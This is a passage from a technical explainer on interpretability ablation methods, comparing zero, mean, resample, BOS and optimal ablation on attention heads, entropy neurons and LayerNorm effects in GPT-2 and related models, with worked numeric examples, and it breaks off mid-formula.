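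The method suits heads that are active on few inputs. Consider two hypothetical heads that each output a single number. On 95% of tokens they are inactive, and the first outputs 0, as a do-nothing head would, while the second outputs 3, like a head that broadcasts a constant. On the other 5%, each head's output rises by 5. If later layers are equally sensitive to every shift in output that ablation causes, the quadratic estimate of the ablation loss gap is proportional to the mean squared shift.

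| Head | Replacement | Shift on idle tokens | Shift on active tokens | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests at 0 | Zero | 0 | −5 | 1.25 |
| Rests at 0 | Mean (0.25) | +0.25 | −4.75 | 1.19 |
| Rests at 0 | Resting value (0) | 0 | −5 | 1.25 |
| Rests at 3 | Zero | −3 | −8 | 11.75 |
| Rests at 3 | Mean (3.25) | +0.25 | −4.75 | 1.19 |
| Rests at 3 | Resting value (3) | 0 | −5 | 1.25 |

Zeroing and BOS ablation are the same for the head that rests at 0. For the head that rests at 3, zeroing appears more than nine times as damaging, because it also removes the constant from the 95% of tokens where the head was idle.

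Mean ablation gives nearly the same total change in loss as BOS ablation but spreads it differently across tokens. It adds a small amount of the head's activity to every idle token, whereas BOS ablation leaves those tokens unchanged. The per-token losses after BOS ablation therefore show where the head matters, but after mean ablation some of the change on idle tokens comes from the replacement itself.

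The BOS token's value is the same in every text, so BOS ablation replaces the head's output with a constant. Li and Janson's optimal ablation includes this constant among its options, so the one it chooses can do no worse on the same data and positions. But the head does produce outputs close to the BOS value, and a researcher can find that value without optimisation or a reference set.

Forcing a head's attention onto BOS only approximates its real resting state. If an idle head normally gives BOS a weight of 0.95, forcing the weight to 1 also removes the 5% that went to other tokens. In a model without a BOS token, the replacement is no longer constant across inputs. A head that rests on a full stop or another delimiter needs its attention forced there instead.

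BOS ablation also cannot measure the benefit of the sink itself. A head that attended to BOS on every input would have a gap of zero, even if later layers relied heavily on the vector it wrote. Running both ablations on the same head would reveal this reliance. A small gap under BOS ablation and a large one under zeroing would mean that the effect of zeroing comes mainly from removing the head's resting output.

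## How do the baselines judge neurons that act through the residual norm?

A resting attention head may write a constant, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. The baselines differ in a similar way for entropy neurons, whose output matters mostly for its length. Zero ablation removes all the length such a neuron adds to the residual stream, while mean ablation keeps the usual amount. A common shortcut in the analysis can also make the neuron look useless under either baseline.

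### How a neuron lowers confidence without favouring a token

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "entropy neuron" after a search for neurons with unusually large output weights. Training penalises large weights, so they tend to survive only if they lower the loss. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model had the 15th-largest output vector, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across vocabulary tokens than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Only the final normalisation layer and the unembedding matrix come after this neuron, so normalisation was the obvious place to look for its effect.

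Such a neuron lengthens the residual stream, so the normalisation layer shrinks all the logits together. To find where such neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. The dozen or so directions amplified least, the effective null space, have almost no effect on the logits, and the six entropy neurons in the study write almost exclusively into this space.

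*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested the idea by fixing the neuron's activation at a series of values and comparing the effects with those of 20 ordinary neurons. Larger activations greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy, and mostly left the rank of the correct token unchanged. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction, had the opposite effect on entropy.

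The paper warns that fixed activation values don't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text, and reports some cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy. This may be because the neuron's output can make the residual stream shorter. For example, if the rest of the stream has a value of −8 along the neuron's direction, adding 5 leaves −3.

### An example with three tokens

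Suppose the rest of the residual stream has a norm of 10 and the neuron writes at right angles to it. The neuron's write has a length of 5 on average and 10 on the current token. Without ablation, the norm is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. Zero ablation reduces it to 10, which multiplies every logit by 1.41. Mean ablation reduces it to √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, which multiplies every logit by 1.26. The table adds two other tokens and a resampled value of 10.

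| Neuron writes | Intact norm | Logits after zero ablation | After mean ablation | After resampling a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | × 1.00 | × 0.89 | × 0.71 |
| 5 | 11.2 | × 1.12 | × 1.00 | × 0.79 |
| 10 | 14.1 | × 1.41 | × 1.26 | × 1.00 |

In this example, zero ablation can only make the model more confident. Mean ablation makes it more confident where the neuron is more active than usual and less confident where the neuron is less active. On the middle token, mean ablation changes nothing, although the logits would be 12% larger without the neuron. Mean ablation therefore tests how the neuron adjusts confidence to the context, but leaves most of the neuron's average contribution to the norm in place.

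Mean ablation doesn't preserve the average norm exactly. If the neuron writes 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the other half, the average intact norm is 12.1, but mean ablation sets the norm to 11.2 on every token. The ablated model is then slightly more confident overall, even though the neuron's average activation is the same.

The effect on loss depends on whether the model's top-ranked token is correct. Suppose the neuron writes 10, and the top-ranked token leads the only other candidate by 2 logits.

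| Ablation | Probability of favourite | Loss if favourite is correct | Loss if rival is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Zero | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Mean | 0.93 | 0.08 | 2.61 |

If the top prediction is correct 88% of the time, as the intact model's probabilities imply, zero ablation raises the average loss by 0.029 and mean ablation raises it by 0.013. Both increases are small because ablation slightly lowers the loss on the many correct predictions while raising it much more on the few wrong ones.

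### Total and direct effects

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through normalisation. Let x be the final residual stream, nᵢ the activation of neuron i, n̄ᵢ its mean and wᵢ its output vector. Mean ablation changes the stream to

x⁻ⁱ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ) wᵢ

The total effect is the average absolute change in loss, scored against true labels, when the normalisation layer recalculates its scale from the ablated stream:

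TE(i) = average of |L(x) − L(x⁻ⁱ)|

The direct effect uses the same ablated stream but keeps the scale from the intact run:

DE(i) = average of |L(x) − L_frozen(x⁻ⁱ)|

The quantity 1 − DE/TE then estimates the share of the effect that depends on normalisation. Because both formulas use absolute changes, decreases in loss on some tokens don't cancel increases on others.

Stolfo and colleagues computed these effects on 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total.

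About 80% of entropy neurons' effect on loss depended on normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. The housekeeping label fits the neurons in those two families less well, because most of their effect on loss doesn't depend on normalisation.

All these figures come from mean ablation, so they describe the neurons' variation around their averages. Stolfo and colleagues mention Katz and Belinkov's earlier suggestion that such neurons might add a constant bias to the residual stream. Mean ablation can't test this because it preserves any constant.

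### What freezing the scale hides

Researchers often freeze the normalisation scale so that the logits are a sum of contributions from all the components. They can then read off how much each component adds to a particular token's logit. This method is called direct logit attribution.

Freezing the norm gives a misleading answer for an entropy neuron. In the three-token example, the divisor stays at 14.1 and the ablation removes a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The logits therefore don't change at all, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a resampled value. The baselines agree because freezing the divisor blocks the neuron's effect through the norm, which is the effect they were supposed to test.

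The error can be large for other components too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared two estimates of how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the correct token's logit. One used the frozen scale, and the other subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recalculated the scale. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed.

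The two papers define "direct effect" differently. Stolfo and colleagues exclude any change in the normalisation scale. The 49% comparison includes that change and excludes only effects that pass through other components. The same entropy neuron can therefore have a tiny direct effect under the first definition and a large one under the second.

The 49% figure also comes from a kind of zero ablation, because subtracting a head's output removes its constant part as well as its variation. Replacing the output with its mean would usually change the norm less, so the error might be smaller.

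### The same neurons in models without LayerNorm

A stricter check is to change the model so that the norm no longer matters. The versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm divide the residual stream by a fixed number, the average scale when LayerNorm was removed, and perform almost as well as the originals after brief fine-tuning. If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, ablating them in these models should have no effect.

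*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* identified the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, in the version without LayerNorm, and in a control that was fine-tuned the same amount but kept its LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean clearly changed the loss in the original, changed it less in the control, and left it unchanged in the version without LayerNorm. GPT-2 Small showed nearly the same pattern.

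The control is important because fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons, possibly by slightly shrinking the effective null space. But their effect disappeared completely only when the scale was fixed. Even then, the neurons had large output vectors and wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. A researcher who looked only at the weights would therefore identify them as entropy neurons in a model where they no longer have that effect.

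The experiment also shows that the average loss poorly reflects what these neurons do. Mean-ablating all three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

This is good evidence that the neurons act through normalisation, but it can't show how much the original model benefits from the norm they add on average. With a fixed divisor, zero ablation should have no effect either, so the two baselines would again give the same result.

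In GPT-2 Small, mean-ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, so disabling these neurons can't account for all of the extra loss. The paper reports that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. However, it describes the XL change as an increase in confidence, and the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence, so the direction of the XL result is unclear.

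### Clipping and repeated text

Mean ablation lowers a neuron's activation on some tokens and raises it on others. To isolate cases where the neuron is unusually active, Stolfo and colleagues also used a clipped version that replaces an activation with the mean only if it is above the mean. In the three-token example, clipping changes the activation only on the token where the neuron writes 10.

Clipping neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small lowered the loss slightly where the model was right and raised it where the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model assigned high probability to "otherapy" after a fragment beginning "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B had the same kind of effect. These results support the hedging interpretation more directly than an average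 change in loss could.

Neuron 2378 is especially active on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. The researchers took 100 tokens of web text, repeated them, and clipped each entropy neuron's activation during the repetition to its mean during the first pass. Clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%. On 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated phrase of six tokens, it reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Clipping two of the other entropy neurons slightly increased the entropy, so entropy neurons don't all affect entropy in the same direction.

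The 70% reduction depends on taking the mean over the first pass. Nothing is repeating then, so clipping to that mean removes the neuron's response to repetition. A mean over the second pass would have included most of that response, and clipping to it would have had a much smaller effect.

In a related experiment on an induction head, a type of head that detects repetition, neuron 2378 normally had an average activation of about 9 during the repetition. BOS ablation of the head reduced this to about 4, while replacing the head's output with its mean over the repeated half reduced it only to about 8. That mean no longer indicates which token to copy, but it still carries a general signal that text is repeating, and the neuron mostly responds to that signal.

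### How other ablations change the scale

Any component that affects the residual norm can change the contributions of all the others. Rescaling therefore matters for much more than entropy neurons, and it can make an important component look less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair, in which the rest of a model partly makes up for an ablated component. They compare the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change expected from the component's direct effect at the original scale:

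self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Some of this comes from later heads and neurons that change their outputs, but normalisation can produce it without them. For a head with nothing but the final normalisation and unembedding after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S is the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ is the scale after it. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The first term is then +0.75 and the second is −0.525, so the correct logit rises by 0.225 although the head was helping. The loss may still get worse, because the logits of wrong tokens grow too.

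Rushing and Nanda compared baselines on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on 100% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. The researchers argue that when a head strongly supports the correct token, its output tends to point the same way as other components' outputs, so removing it reduces the norm of the residual stream, and an unrelated replacement rarely restores the norm.

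The percentages measure how often the scale shrank, not by how much. The researchers also chose this head because it shows the effect well. For another head in the same layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head was contributing positively. But for one GPT-2 Small head, all three baselines changed the scale by similar amounts.

Across models, they estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They measured this with resample ablation on the tokens where each head contributes most, limiting the share on each token to between 0 and 100%. They call the figure a rough indication because many shares would be extreme without that limit. They also note that it could partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same 30% as a share of all self-repair, which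 is a different quantity. The evidence supports a contribution from normalisation, but not a precise percentage for either quantity.

Later work suggests that rescaling occurs alongside genuine self-repair but does not cause all of it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when the main heads for a task are missing. In GPT-2 Small, it froze the scale of every normalisation layer at its intact-model value during ablation. This raised its score for detecting backup heads from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Freezing the scale removed background changes that had made the backup heads harder to pick out, whereas it would have removed the backup signal itself if rescaling had produced that signal.

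The norm can also grow after an intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) replaces a component's signal with a larger one of the opposite kind. Suppose a component supplies 3 units in one direction of a stream with norm 10. Deleting it reduces the norm to 9.5, replacing it with −3 leaves the norm at 10, and replacing it with −6 raises the norm to 11.3. The paper therefore uses a frozen-scale control for deletions and treats its swaps separately. Resampling can also raise the norm if the new value is larger than the original or better aligned with the other components.

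Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm, to keep the model closer to its normal state. This is sensible for a head that mainly carries information, because a change in the LayerNorm scale is mostly a side effect of ablating it. For an entropy neuron, however, the change in scale is the main effect, and freezing would remove it from the result. Running the ablation once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen is informative for both kinds of component.

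### Has anyone compared zero and mean ablation on entropy neurons?

No published experiment appears to compare how zero and mean ablation of entropy neurons affect loss. Recent work still uses mean ablation. *INTRYGUE* (2026), for example, reports that mean-ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of a model's answers on a question-answering benchmark, while mean-ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

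Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing the baselines, in *Context Copying Modulation*. They gave five models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activations of entropy neurons with five different values and counted how often the model changed the source of its answer, for example from its own knowledge to the prompt. The low and high values lie up to three standard deviations from the mean, within the range each neuron reached.

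| Replacement | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Mistral-7B | Phi-1.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Median | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Most common value | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Low value | 0.5% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| High value | 7.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The choice of replacement value barely matters in Phi-1.5, but in Llama-3-8B the share ranges from 0.1% to 99.5% depending on the value. The 93.8% in GPT-2 is puzzling because using the median changed almost nothing. At the least, it shows that replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value doesn't always have a mild effect.

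However, the experiment is weak evidence about the neurons' housekeeping role. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which token is most likely, and the model always chose that token. A pure change of scale would therefore score about 0%, however much it altered the model's confidence. Most of the switches must come from other effects of the replacement. Tighidet and colleagues also computed the averages over the same prompts, all of which repeat a phrase. If repetition activates these neurons as it does in GPT-2 Small, the mean preserves much of that response.

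*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation directly, but on neurons involved in grammar. It measured how much each method reduced accuracy across a range of grammatical tests. The correlation between the two sets of reductions was 0.988 or higher in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The paper links GPT-2's low correlation to its mean activations, which are often clearly different from zero.

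Its mean ablation is unusual because it replaces every ablated unit's activation with a single mean taken over all units in all layers. In the five models with high correlations, this mean was around 0.0001 or smaller, so mean and zero ablation used almost the same replacement value. Their agreement is not evidence about neurons with large averages of their own, because replacing activations with a pooled mean removes those averages.

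A direct comparison of the baselines on entropy neurons would be easier to interpret than zeroing massive activations. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a last-layer neuron, so zeroing it can't cause unusual behaviour in later blocks. Researchers could also predict the result from recorded activations. If a neuron's average contribution is at right angles to the rest of the residual stream and one-tenth as long, removing it multiplies the logits by only √1.01, or about 1.005.

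The prediction changes if other components already write in the same direction. Suppose the rest of the stream has a norm of 10, with 6 units along the neuron's direction and 8 at right angles to it. If the neuron adds 1 more unit, the norm rises to √(8² + 7²), or 10.6, so zeroing the neuron multiplies the logits by 1.06. Several entropy neurons share the small effective null space of GPT-2 Small, so their standing contributions may overlap. Zero tests should therefore include ablating them together as well as one at a time.

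## How much of the measured damage comes from the replacement value?

Most components, unlike a last-layer neuron, feed into many later blocks, so the ablation loss gap combines the loss from removing the component with the loss from how those blocks process the replacement value. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to separate these two effects. It works well for components that carry information, but it gives housekeeping components a score near zero however much the model depends on them.

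### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson attribute the damage to deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the input that the component's real output carried. Spoofing takes two forms. The replacement may cause later layers to treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may contradict what other components supply and so produce internal states that never occurred in training.

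They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, which diverges from the original prediction by ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the component's output on x′ replaces its output on x, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both ablations remove the same information, so everything above 0.69 comes from the misleading value.

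The same thing happens with less extreme probabilities. Suppose the classifier normally gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Giving each label a probability of 0.5 instead raises the loss by 0.64, while receiving the other input's value raises it by 4.50. Resample ablation draws each input half the time, so it raises the loss by 2.25 on average, and deletion accounts for only 28% of that increase.

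### Why no fixed replacement can beat the best constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? Optimal ablation answers it with the constant c* that minimises

g(c) = average over x of the loss of M(x, c) against M(x)

The proof that this is the best possible replacement is short. Suppose another method uses a replacement C, which may be random but doesn't depend on the input x. Whenever C takes a particular value c, the average loss is g(c), because the value of C gives no clue about which input the model is processing. The method's overall loss is therefore the average of g(C), and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

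average of g(C) ≥ g(c*)

This covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual replacement, which substitutes the component's output on an edited copy of the same prompt. That output depends on x and may carry useful information about it, so it could in principle do better than any constant.

Since neither C nor c* carries information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between the two gaps to spoofing. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing. In the two-input example, the component may have no value that makes the model split its prediction evenly between the two answers. If every value produces a confident answer, the best constant is right on one input and wrong on the other, so its average gap is 2.25, the same as for resampling. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem for components that normally convey strong and exact information.

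The gap could also understate how much the model relies on the component if a tuned constant activates a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken this argument.

There is no formula for c*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the search stops early, the measured optimal gap is too large, which makes their estimate of spoofing too small.

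### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six replacements on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their counterfactual replacement uses the component's output on the same sentence with random names, and the counterfactual mean averages that output over such sentences. The second column below gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's gap, for the median attention head or MLP block. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the counterfactual ranking.

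| Replacement | Optimal gap as share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Researchers commonly use zero, mean and resample ablation to measure importance, but for the median component, the choice of replacement value accounts for at least 89% of the zero gap, 67% of the mean gap and 82% of the resample gap.

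Li and Janson compare other rankings with the counterfactual one because an edited prompt keeps most of the original words and so introduces few contradictions. The counterfactual ranking isn't a ground truth, but its high correlation with optimal ablation is still informative. Optimal ablation matches it more closely than resampling does, even though resampling, like counterfactual replacement, uses values the component produced, while optimal ablation uses a tuned constant that the component may never produce. Zero ablation agrees least, as one would expect if some components have large constant parts that only zeroing removes.

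The optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap, 0.0296, is more than eight times the average optimal gap. For a few components, replacing the output with a counterfactual value must therefore do far more damage than replacing it with the best constant. These may be heads that copy names, since a head that outputs a random name pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer.

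The difference is also large when most of the model is ablated at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits made up of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and ablated the rest. With optimal constants, the best circuit's loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

The choice of replacement also changes how good an older, hand-built circuit for this task looks. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson conclude that the other methods had exaggerated the hand-built circuit's faults. This is plausible, although the optimal constants also give every circuit some help, because they can supply anything all the prompts have in common, such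 as the fact that the next word is a name.

### Why a housekeeping component scores near zero

Suppose a component outputs the same value k on every input. Replacing its output with the constant k leaves the model unchanged, so the best constant is at least as good as the component's own output. If the loss is measured against the intact model's predictions, the optimal gap is zero. If it is measured against true labels, another constant may give a lower loss than k, making the gap negative. Either way, the component cannot receive a positive score, even if the model fails without it.

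This follows from the definition. LLaMA2-13B comes close to this case, because setting its massive activations to their means barely changes its perplexity. A constant tuned on the same loss can't do worse than the mean, so the gap under optimal ablation must be negligible or negative, whereas the gap under zero ablation is 7.07.

Under Li and Janson's definitions, practically all of that 7.07 counts as spoofing. The label is misleading here because their only other category, deletion, covers the loss of information about the input. Removing a constant loses no such information, so the resulting damage is counted as spoofing, along with any erratic behavior caused by the value zero. An engineer who wanted to remove the massive activations would care about both effects, but optimal ablation excludes both.

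A near-zero optimal gap therefore supports only Li and Janson's narrower claim that the component provides no relevant information for the task. In GPT-2 XL, for example, they replaced the last-token outputs of all attention layers after a given layer with trained constants. When that layer was about 35 of 48 or later, the predictions diverged from the intact model's by less than 0.01. The later attention layers evidently add little information at that position. The experiment doesn't test whether the model could manage without the constants, because it supplies them.

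Optimal ablation would treat an entropy neuron similarly. For the neuron that writes 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets the final norm to 11.2 everywhere. A constant of about 6.1 raises the norm to 11.7, which puts the scale of the logits midway between its two intact values and probably does less damage. The optimal gap would then measure how much the neuron's adjustments to context matter, because the constant would still provide the neuron's average reduction in confidence.

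A single constant fits poorly if a housekeeping component switches between two states, like an early MLP that writes a large value at the first full stop but not at ordinary words. Li and Janson propose an extension that trains several constants and uses whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. If two constants worked well and one did not, that would suggest the component acts as a switch. However, their formula selects the constant by its loss on the true label, which gives the ablated model some information about the answer.

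### Do ordinary components show the same disagreement?

Housekeeping components are an extreme case, but the baselines can also give conflicting results for a head that seems to do ordinary work. One person tested which attention heads in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B drive a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated token. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's internal state into more interpretable parts. The test used 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeat.

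| Head | Change in feature when zeroed | Change in feature when set to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, but mean ablation suggests that no single head does. One explanation is that zero is off-distribution and disturbs the feature for reasons unrelated to repetition. But the mean may also have hidden a real effect. It was averaged over the same sequences, which all contain a repeat, so it could preserve a general signal that something is repeating. Averages over repeated text did the same for an induction head in GPT-2 small. Means from text without repeats would help decide between these explanations.

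This result comes from one layer of one model and concerns a feature's activation, not the loss. Even in that layer, the two baselines don't always disagree. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature, related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either baseline.

Larger comparisons have found more agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. It zero-ablated each task's circuit, measured accuracy on every task, and repeated the test with mean ablation. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuit was found. It was at least 0.91 when these circuits included only the most consistently used neurons.

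This is good evidence that the baselines usually agree about the main circuits for a task. It says much less about housekeeping, because of how the paper chose the circuits. Both of its selection methods score a component by multiplying a gradient by the change in the component's output between an original prompt and an altered one:

score = (change in output) · (gradient)

If a component's output is constant, its change is zero, so it scores zero and never enters a circuit. This method therefore leaves out the components on which zero and mean ablation should disagree most.

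Accuracy can also make the baselines look more alike than they are. If both ablations ruin performance on a task, accuracy will be the same even if one makes the model mildly uncertain and the other makes it confidently wrong. The damage measured with two baselines can also be highly correlated even when it is consistently larger with one of them.

One difference between the baselines remained in this study. Removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit, and this gap was larger with means than with zeros. The average gap was 36.1 percentage points with means and 29.4 with zeros under one selection method, and 30.7 and 26.8 under the other. Zeroing may narrow the gap because it also removes constants that all the tasks need, which would add to the damage from removing the wrong circuit.

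The agreement that Pochinkov and colleagues found in Mistral 7B is also weak evidence about housekeeping, because most of the neurons they ablated have means close to zero.

### When another input's value does more harm than zero

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares three replacements for the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the last token: zero, its mean, and its value on a similar prompt. The tests used GPT-2 small and prompts that ask for a fact, such as who owns a company. Each score is the average squared change in the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer, divided by twice the variance of that lead. The zero-ablation scores in the table follow from the differences the paper reports.

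| Part of the model | Value from similar prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention in layer 9 (counting from 0) | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

Substituting a value from another prompt disturbed the answer more than substituting zero or the mean. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that both parts carry content, and correctly note that the conclusion is the same for both baselines. However, the agreement does not extend to how the parts rank. The main text ranks the first MLP ninth of 24 parts under zero ablation, while the appendix ranks it first under mean ablation.

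The paper describes mean ablation as the gentler method, but its figures imply that mean ablation is harsher for both parts, which contradicts the quadratic estimate. Sampling noise could explain the result for the first MLP, whose 95% confidence interval under mean ablation runs from 0.078 to 0.132. It is a less convincing explanation for the attention layer, whose interval of 0.022 to 0.033 is well above 0.009.

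Guo and colleagues also prove a result close to the quadratic estimate. Under their assumptions, the score from using another prompt's value measures the component's variation, while the score from zeroing measures half of that variation plus half of the squared mean. The first score can therefore be at most twice the second. In the main experiment, the ratio for the first MLP was 2.31 in GPT-2 small and 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Qwen ratio is too far above the limit to be a small error in the approximation, and it suggests strong spoofing, in which a wrong value does much more harm than no value.

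For a component that mainly supplies a constant, the ratio should be below 1, because resampling from another prompt keeps the constant and zeroing removes it. The first MLP of GPT-2 small had a ratio below 1 on the name-completion task, so it appears to carry content on one task and supply something fixed on another. The fixed part may be what all the name prompts have in common, so a ratio below 1 on templated text isn't enough to identify a housekeeping component.

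### Removing a circuit or keeping only the circuit

Two baselines can agree on one measurement and disagree on another, even for the same components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and identified a small circuit behind each of its predictions. The circuits were drawn from the model's 46,080 units, each a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Oskin then ran one test that replaced only the circuit and another that replaced everything else.

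| Replacement | Circuit replaced: prediction changes | Everything else replaced: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

When only the circuit is replaced, the three baselines differ by at most seven percentage points. The circuit's large contributions to the predicted token disappear whichever value replaces them. When everything except the circuit is replaced, the choice of baseline matters much more, and zeroing makes the circuit look about ten times as successful as resampling does.

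Oskin attributes this to the contributions that the circuit leaves out. In the intact model, the components that push against the predicted token have a combined effect about twenty times the net push towards it. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposition, so the predicted token's logit can be higher than in the intact model. Some of the circuit's success under zero ablation therefore comes from replacing the other components with zeros. In a related test, zeroing every component at the position, with no circuit kept, still gave the right token for 12% of predictions.

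Oskin also tried a replacement designed to preserve housekeeping. About three quarters of what each layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, whatever token the model is about to predict. Using this function in place of the missing components gives later layers a more normal input than zeros do. A search for the smallest set that could still produce the prediction found a median of 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros.

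The similar sizes suggest that small sufficient sets aren't just a product of blanking out the rest of the model. The linear function keeps the model closer to its normal state than a constant would, but because its input is the current residual stream, it still passes on some of the information about the text that the ablated components carried. By itself it gave the right token for a quarter of predictions, and Oskin excluded those predictions from the comparison.

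## What happens to the loss when a model is trained to do without the component?

The ablations described so far, including Oskin's linear one, leave the model's other weights fixed. To let those weights change, researchers train a model without the component, or with a designed replacement for it, and compare its loss with that of an ordinary model.

### How retraining differs from ablation

Let θ be the weights of an ordinary trained model, and θ′ the weights that training finds when the component is missing. If L is the loss with the component and L₋ the loss without it, both scored against true labels, then

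zero-ablation gap = L₋(θ) − L(θ)

retraining gap = L₋(θ′) − L(θ)

A model trained without the component could still end up with the old weights θ. If training finds the best weights available, L₋(θ′) can't be higher than L₋(θ), so the retraining gap can't exceed the zero-ablation gap and may be far smaller.

Suppose an early component adds a constant k = 2,500 to a signal x, and a later layer computes

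output = 0.01 · (x + k) − 20

When x is 0, the output is 5. Zeroing k changes it to −20, which could ruin the predictions. But a model trained without the component can learn a bias of +5 instead of −20, which gives the same output as the original model for every x. The original model needs the component because its bias of −20 is only correct when k is present, but a model with the same architecture can be trained to do without it.

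Retraining without the component shows whether a model of this design needs it, but not whether a given trained model relies on it. When Shi and colleagues fully masked the first token in Qwen3-4B, accuracy collapsed without further training but stayed close to normal when they fine-tuned the model with the mask in place.

### Learned biases in place of massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues suspected that models form massive activations because standard attention has no bias of its own. They gave every head in a small GPT-2 an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, which are learned parameters that don't depend on the text. With Z as the sum of all the exponentials, including the one for k′, the head's output becomes

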